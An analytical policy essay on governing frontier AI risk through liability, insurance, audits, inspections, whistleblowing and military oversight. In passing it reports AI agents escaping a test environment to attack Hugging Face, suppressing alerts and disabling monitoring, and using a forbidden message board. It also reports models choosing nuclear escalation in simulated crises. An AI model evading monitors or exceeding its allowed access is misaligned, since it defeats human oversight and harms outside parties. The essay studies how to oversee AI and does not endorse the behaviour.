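Suppose an AI developer could spend $200 million on a safety measure that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society would gain half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, in expectation. But a developer that can pay only $20 billion will lose $20 billion in a disaster of any larger size. From its point of view, the measure saves half a percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, so it declines. It would break even only if it had $40 billion to lose:

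$200 million ÷ 0.005 = $40 billion

This calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts counted the $200 million measure as part of proper care, adopting it would remove the whole 1 percent chance of losing everything, and the developer would break even at $20 billion.

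Negligence has its own weaknesses, though. Judges and juries have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and AI developers themselves disagree about that. A negligence rule also does little to discourage a project that is dangerous even when run carefully, because a careful company owes no damages if the project causes harm.

### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A company with that much to lose would count the full $5 billion in the example and buy the safety measure. In 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, it would have counted only $20 million.

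However, market value mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out many of those, so victims would collect far less than $1.75 trillion. The shortfall matters more for compensation than for deterrence, because shareholders can lose everything even if little of the money reaches the victims.

The worst harms exceed even this valuation. US agencies value each death that a regulation prevents at roughly $13 million. On that basis, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost $130 trillion, more than 70 times what Anthropic was worth. Damages beyond the amount that would ruin a company add no deterrence, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no courts to award them. Anthropic's smaller competitors also have less to lose. A start-up with $3 billion would value the measure in the example at $15 million.

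A government can get round this limit by penalising the missing precaution instead of the disaster. For the developer with $20 billion, the precaution costs $100 million more than it is worth to the company, so a fine slightly above $100 million would persuade it to take the precaution if inspectors were certain to notice the omission. If they noticed half the time, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. The company could pay either fine. The same reasoning favoured a penalty on haste itself in the race between two developers. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about a hundredth of what this example requires, and any such fine depends on somebody detecting the omission.

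### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, thinks liability can do much more than it does now. In the magazine article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies strict liability to such activities because they endanger other people even when done carefully.

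Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When a company causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, a court would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

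Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but a developer with $20 billion would count only $20 million of it. Under Weil's approach, if the accident happened, a court could award the $100 million in compensation plus

$1 billion ÷ 0.10 = $10 billion

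The developer would then face a 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost equal to the $1 billion it would otherwise mostly ignore. This works only if smaller accidents are fairly likely. If a smaller accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

Existing US law is a serious obstacle. In a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that current law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Both rulings rest on the Constitution, so a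 new statute might not overcome them.

Courts would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. They can consult statistics for a car crash, but for loss of control of an AI system they would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Depending on which estimate they chose, the $10 billion award in the example could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion.

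A third objection is that companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the developer cut the chance of the small accident from 10 percent to 1 percent and courts still awarded $10 billion, its expected punitive damages would fall by $900 million, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. In a discussion of the forum post, Weil agrees that this is a real problem and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. Awards would then be largest when preventing the accident would also help to prevent the catastrophe. That improves the incentive, but the court would have to estimate another uncertain quantity, and developers would still be tempted to hide an accident that could cost them $10 billion.

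Other legal scholars would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the central policy problem directly, because frontier developers impose risks on everyone else. Shavell argued in a 1984 article that liability works better when companies know much more than regulators about their own risks, and regulation works better when companies can't pay or victims are unlikely to sue. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

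Dean Ball is more critical of liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that it would leave the first real standards for AI to judges and juries with no expertise, ruling on whichever cases came up. Victims sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more at fault. Ball's main concern is liability for misuse by customers. Since people can use intelligence for almost anything, almost any harm might count as foreseeable. Ball points out that phone companies don't have to compensate victims of telephone fraud.

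But Ball accepts liability for what a developer's systems do while the developer itself is running them, and gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers. Something very close to this happened to Hugging Face a year later. Weil and Ball disagree about customers' misuse and punitive damages, but both would let the victim of an escaped test agent sue the developer.

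### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent case over the break-in came from a government, not the victim. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is the economist's argument about externalities.

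*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total roughly $200,000. The court might count very differently, but the state's other demands matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

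Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it would apply to OpenAI's conduct before any catastrophe. But the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, and somebody would have to check that OpenAI was doing it.

The state's investigation shows how hard that could be. Bonta had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

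The complaint also relies on information that OpenAI chose to publish. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Courts need such evidence, but other developers may respond by publishing less. ARI's blueprint for a federal law would partly address this by barring penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, while still allowing them for the conduct disclosed.

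A state can also sue the people in charge. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that names Altman personally and includes claims of negligence and strict liability. An executive may fear a personal judgment more than a corporate one, but individuals can pay much less than companies can. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of Tepco, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, then worth almost $100 billion. None of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

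### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk that exceeds its assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell considers a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000.

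Few judgment-proof companies will buy enough insurance voluntarily, since part of the premium would pay for losses they would otherwise leave to the victims. Weil therefore wants to make insurance compulsory. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

If the AI developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, the safety measure would reduce its fair premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the developer would be willing to spend $200 million on the measure. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has adopted the measure. Otherwise the insurer will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will have even less reason to be careful because the insurer now pays for much of the damage.

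Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets. In the example, a $40 billion minimum would ensure that every developer had enough at stake to want the measure. It would also exclude careful developers with less money and reduce the number of companies that control the technology.

An insurer can verify equipment more easily than behaviour, as Shavell noted in 1986 when comparing safety devices at a nuclear plant with the training of its operators. An insurer could check that an AI developer's monitors were running, but would struggle to judge whether a new training method had made a model more likely to cheat. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that insurers could price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. Insurers' ability to pay is also limited. The broker Aon estimated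 that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, less than the cost of a single $1 trillion disaster.

### The nuclear scheme

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wouldn't build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous lawsuits. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million, or 8 percent of the estimated damage.

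Contributions from reactor operators have since replaced the government's share. Each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress has promised only to consider further action. The worst US accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

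The second layer gives every operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants and grade them. The industry's property insurer uses the grades when setting premiums. A similar fund for frontier AI would impose a direct cost on the companies that signed the White House accord when one of the others fails, which they don't face now. The fund would work best if the companies could inspect one another, but that would mean revealing commercial secrets to rivals.

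A capped scheme may cover only a fraction of the damage from a major accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $150 billion), around ten times what the US scheme could pay. But Tepco's liability was strict and, on paper, unlimited, and that didn't make the company act on a rare danger it already knew about. In 2008 its own staff had calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. Tepco still postponed building higher defences, and the state rescued it after the accident.

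### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Requirements to set money aside have changed behaviour in a less dangerous industry. Texas oil and gas producers must plug their wells when production ends, but small companies often went bankrupt and left the job to the state. In 2001 Texas legislators decided to require all producers to post a bond or equivalent security. A bonding company pays the state if the producer doesn't meet its obligations, so it charges risky producers more and refuses some of them. The bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells a company had.

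The economist Judson Boomhower studied the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The state phased in the rule as producers renewed their yearly licences, so he could compare producers that already needed a bond with those that didn't yet. About 6 percent of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mostly small and had worse environmental records than those that stayed. Larger producers took over many of their wells. The number of abandoned wells fell by around two-thirds, and violations of rules protecting water fell by about a quarter. Large producers, which accounted for most of the oil, hardly changed their output.

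This is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real and that a fairly small bond can reduce it. But bonding companies could price the risk because Texas had thousands of producers and a long record of abandoned wells, and the bonds were large enough to cover much of the likely cost. Neither is true of an AI catastrophe. The finding that carries over best is that requiring companies to find a willing insurer can drive out those that no insurer will cover. With only a handful of frontier developers, though, insurers might refuse all of them, or accept all of them in the hope of winning their other business.

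### What inspections achieve

If insurers and courts can't see how carefully a company works, someone has to inspect it. The best evidence that inspections help comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random among companies in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Because the agency chose at random, the two groups probably didn't differ much beforehand.

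Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that the inspections had reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival. The drop in injuries counts against the idea that inspections only teach companies to produce the right paperwork, since the researchers measured injury claims and not compliance.

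Ordinary injuries are common enough to count, though, and inspectors know what an unguarded machine looks like. A catastrophe may have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe from explosions and leaks. An inspector who made AI agents cheat less often on everyday tasks could give a developer the same false confidence that it won't lose control of them.

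Inspections also need to be backed by penalties. In a later experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for officials to inspect a random half of 960 industrial plants about twice as often as usual. The officials found more violations but seldom imposed costly penalties, and average pollution hardly fell. Officials had already been using their judgment to concentrate on the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less. A regulator of frontier AI could inspect every developer, so it wouldn't have to choose whom to visit, but it would need penalties large enough to matter to a rich developer.

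### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The same four economists ran an earlier experiment with private auditors, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

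The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

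The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking selection and payment away from the plants and how much from the repeat measurements. It does show that the same profession, measuring the same kind of smoke, can report honestly or dishonestly depending on its incentives.

Of the three studies, this one applies best to rare catastrophes because it concerns the honesty of a report. An auditor can report truthfully or falsely on whether a developer ran its monitors, even if no catastrophe ever occurs. Repeating the checks would be harder than having a second technician measure the same chimney, because a second evaluator needs access to the same model, tools and internal records.

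### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian-language article for InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

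Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess or own shares in it. METR has previously said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting company that has a business partnership with it to help other companies use Claude, so Accenture has more reason than METR to keep Anthropic happy.

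In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Goodfire is a for-profit company that sells tools for understanding AI models, so the developers it assesses are also potential customers.

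Both companies chose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. A month before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The ban on vetoes addresses part of this criticism. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

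Even an evaluator that takes no money may want the company to invite it back. A similar worry applies to METR's report on the break-in, though METR disclosed it voluntarily, unlike the auditors in Gujarat. Still, readers can trust the criticisms in an embedded evaluator's report more than they can trust that a lack of criticism means there was no problem.

The evaluators have one clear advantage over a court, which is better access to information. If California's complaint is accurate, the state learned much less from its subpoena than METR learns by working in the office. Voluntary access is therefore useful for finding problems early, particularly ones the company wants to fix. It is least reliable when the evaluator finds a problem that would be very expensive to fix, because the company can then limit the next investigation.

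### Government examiners

ARI proposes examiners whom a developer couldn't dismiss. Some government teams would test each covered developer's models and other teams would inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Testing can show that a model has passed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and an inspection can show that the developer never tested for it. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. The government would always make the second judgment itself.

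Private verifiers could later take over some of the first task. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for them yet, and Scott Singer and colleagues likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. In ARI's final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. If two verifiers' findings differed markedly, a review would follow.

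This is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, with the second verifier in place of the repeat measurements. It is untested in AI, and it would need skilled examiners, who could earn far more at the companies. The Federal Reserve is also an imperfect model, since its supervisors found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't make the bank fix them in time. ARI's plan would let officials stop dangerous work for 72 hours, with a court deciding on any extension. That power would help only if officials were willing to use it against a company that many customers, possibly including the government, depend on.

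### Certification in exchange for a liability shield

Ball would leave most of the checking to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them, and each would set safety standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. As long as a developer kept its certificate, victims couldn't sue it for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. This protection wouldn't cover a developer's internal use of AI, or a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

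The idea builds on *regulatory markets*, which Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed in 2023. In their version, companies must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch between them, so regulators compete on cost and quality. Ball hopes that competition will produce better oversight methods, including ones that use AI.

Competition could also produce lenient regulators, as it did with the auditors in Gujarat. Lorica cites the credit rating agencies that were paid by the banks selling mortgage investments and gave top grades to many bad ones before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's safeguard is that if the commission revokes an organisation's licence for negligence, all its clients lose their shield, which gives developers a reason to avoid an organisation that certifies careless competitors. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if that would also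 expose careful companies, and if they wait for a major harm to prove negligence, they will be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

A shield is also worth only what the developer would otherwise have paid. A developer that could pay only $20 billion for a $1 trillion harm gains little from protection against the remaining $980 billion. Ball's offer would therefore appeal more to rich companies that fear lawsuits than to poor companies willing to gamble. For the largest harms, Ball suggests that a legislature could remove the shield or replace it with a presumption, which victims could try to disprove, that the developer took reasonable care. Removing it would preserve more of the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. ARI rejects this trade and says that passing an examination should never protect a developer from being sued.

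*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes another penalty that doesn't depend on a company's assets. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose confidentially how they trained and tested them. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would also break the law, so suspending a registration could quickly cut off a model's sales. Even a judgment-proof company would then lose future revenue from the model. But the threat of lost sales wouldn't deter a developer that only used its model internally, and Hadfield leaves open whether the registration check should apply to such use.

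### Employees who report dangers

Employees can notice problems that outside examiners have not thought to ask about. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies. Of the cases with an outside source, employees brought 17 percent to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Of the employees who could be named, 82 percent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their jobs changed significantly.

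OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel their valuable shares if they refused. After a public outcry in May 2024, the company dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

California now bans retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person each month what they are doing about the report. This would help an employee whose managers had ignored a warning, as OpenAI's executives apparently did before the break-in. But the AI law protects only staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using a forbidden message board might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and might not recognise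 the message board as a catastrophic danger. ARI would let a whistleblower's report trigger a government examination, so the employee wouldn't have to prove the danger alone.

Protection from retaliation doesn't reward anyone for speaking up. In the fraud study, employees revealed 41 percent of cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of large penalties. At the same rates, a $1 million fine under California's AI law would earn an employee at most $300,000, which is little to someone who owns millions of dollars of the company's shares.

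## Militaries and governments as the actors

Fines, lawsuits and inspections restrain companies because the government enforces them. When the government itself uses dangerous AI, it has to restrain its own staff. The US government builds AI in its own laboratories and buys it from companies it regulates. It also writes the rules for both, so it can exempt itself from those it finds inconvenient.

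Most of the pressures that restrain companies are also weaker for militaries. US law bars claims against the government over combat in wartime, and in 1988 the Supreme Court gave contractors similar protection for equipment built to the military's specifications. A military has no shareholders who lose money when it causes harm, and secrecy keeps out independent evaluators. Its rivals are other states, and no court can order them to slow down.

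But a state isn't a single actor, and one branch can check another. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, regulated it and made the country's nuclear weapons until Congress split it up in 1974. The weapons plants continued to oversee their own safety. In 1988 Congress created a civilian board with access to these secret sites. The board can't give orders, but it publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. Congress could create something similar for military AI.

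### How military AI could lead to catastrophe

Kemp counts militaries among the organisations most likely to cause a catastrophe, but his argument doesn't cover what AI would add. Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke address this in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, and that using AI in, around or against nuclear forces is considerably more dangerous.

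Nuclear command is the chain that runs from the sensors that detect an attack to the people who can order a launch. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to learn from simulations, since nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. An officer who has seen such a system get it right a thousand times may also hesitate to overrule it.

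AI could make nuclear war more likely even if humans make every decision to launch. States rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. A state that feared AI could find them might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them, whether or not the tracking worked.

Faster escalation is a danger in conventional war too. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. The fall stopped after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. Two militaries whose AI systems react to each other could escalate just as quickly, and no outside body has the power to pause both.

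Some evidence suggests that current models would escalate. In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. The models had nothing to lose and may have treated the crises as fiction, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a real adviser would recommend a strike. The result is still some evidence against the hope that AI will be a calming influence.

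An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human action once someone has switched it on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that such weapons could kill on a massive scale, because an attacker wouldn't need a human operator for each one. Maas and colleagues answer that production limits and costs make swarms of them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. Production now looks like less of an obstacle, since Ukraine says it made about two million drones in 2024. But most of those needed a pilot and had a short range, whereas a single hydrogen bomb can destroy a city. For now, autonomous weapons seem more likely to contribute to a catastrophe by starting or speeding up a war between nuclear powers than by killing on a massive scale themselves.

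### What the rules leave out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors and intelligence agencies as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law on armed conflict is a better framework for military AI.

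The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force adopts a system made for an army, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must comply with the Act, although the army's use stays outside it. The exemption refers only to AI systems, so a frontier developer with civilian customers must still test its general-purpose model for systemic risk. The main gap is a model that a government builds or commissions for itself and never puts on the market.

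The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The department writes and applies this policy itself, and can change it.

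### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to limits stricter than the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the department use it even for offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

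In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. No US law specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so the wording would leave the department's own directive as the main limit on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

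At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military technology, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A narrower formal designation followed on 3 March.

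The government has a serious case, because an army has to know that its tools will work when it needs them, and a supplier with its own view of which missions are acceptable makes that less certain. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a critical product. This position rests on the democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company.

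The stronger claim, that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, has less support. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied on its distrust of Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the court cited.

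Two courts then reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the first law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

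By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, as BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October. It had missed its own deadline at the end of August because so many of its systems contained the model, and it had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs the military's Maven intelligence platform, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but nothing public contradicts it.

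### What a supplier can and can't do

Anthropic kept its own technology out of the uses it objected to, but it didn't stop the military from pursuing those uses with someone else's. Even a complete victory in court wouldn't change that, because Anthropic (2026) accepts in its brief to the appeals court that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

The case also showed that a supplier can enforce little after the sale. To rebut the charge of sabotage, Anthropic had to show that it could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off. The same evidence shows that it could not detect a breach of its two limits, which were contractual promises that depended on the customer's honesty.

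A supplier could enforce its limits by training the model to refuse. The appeals court said the department reasonably feared this. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Regulators see a refusal that the customer can't remove as a safeguard, while generals see it as a defect. Military buyers will therefore reward suppliers for reliable obedience and penalise them for independent limits, even when both come from the same alignment research.

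Suppliers would have more power if they acted together. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If those vendors had refused too, the department would not have had that option. Some of the vendors' staff might have supported a joint refusal. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. But a government that can threaten to compel one company can threaten several, and other governments have their own suppliers, so a limit that binds rival militaries has to come from the states themselves.

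### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives different duties to different classes of state. The five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The same enrichment plant is therefore subject to different rules depending on which country owns it. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend the same approach for AI developers.

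Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on material. Each state declared its uranium and plutonium, and the inspectors checked that none was missing. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The weakness of this system became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Some of the work had gone on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly.

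The agency responded by paying more attention to the state as a whole. Since 1997 it has asked countries to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. Inspectors also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared material, and study satellite images and trade records. They can then judge whether a country's entire nuclear programme is consistent with peaceful use. Russia and some other countries have objected that this leaves too much to the agency's discretion, much as critics of the US government's reviews of AI models object to secret standards.

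In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. Today there are nine. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its records. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because American protection also persuaded several allies that they didn't need their own weapons. The treaty also has clear failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

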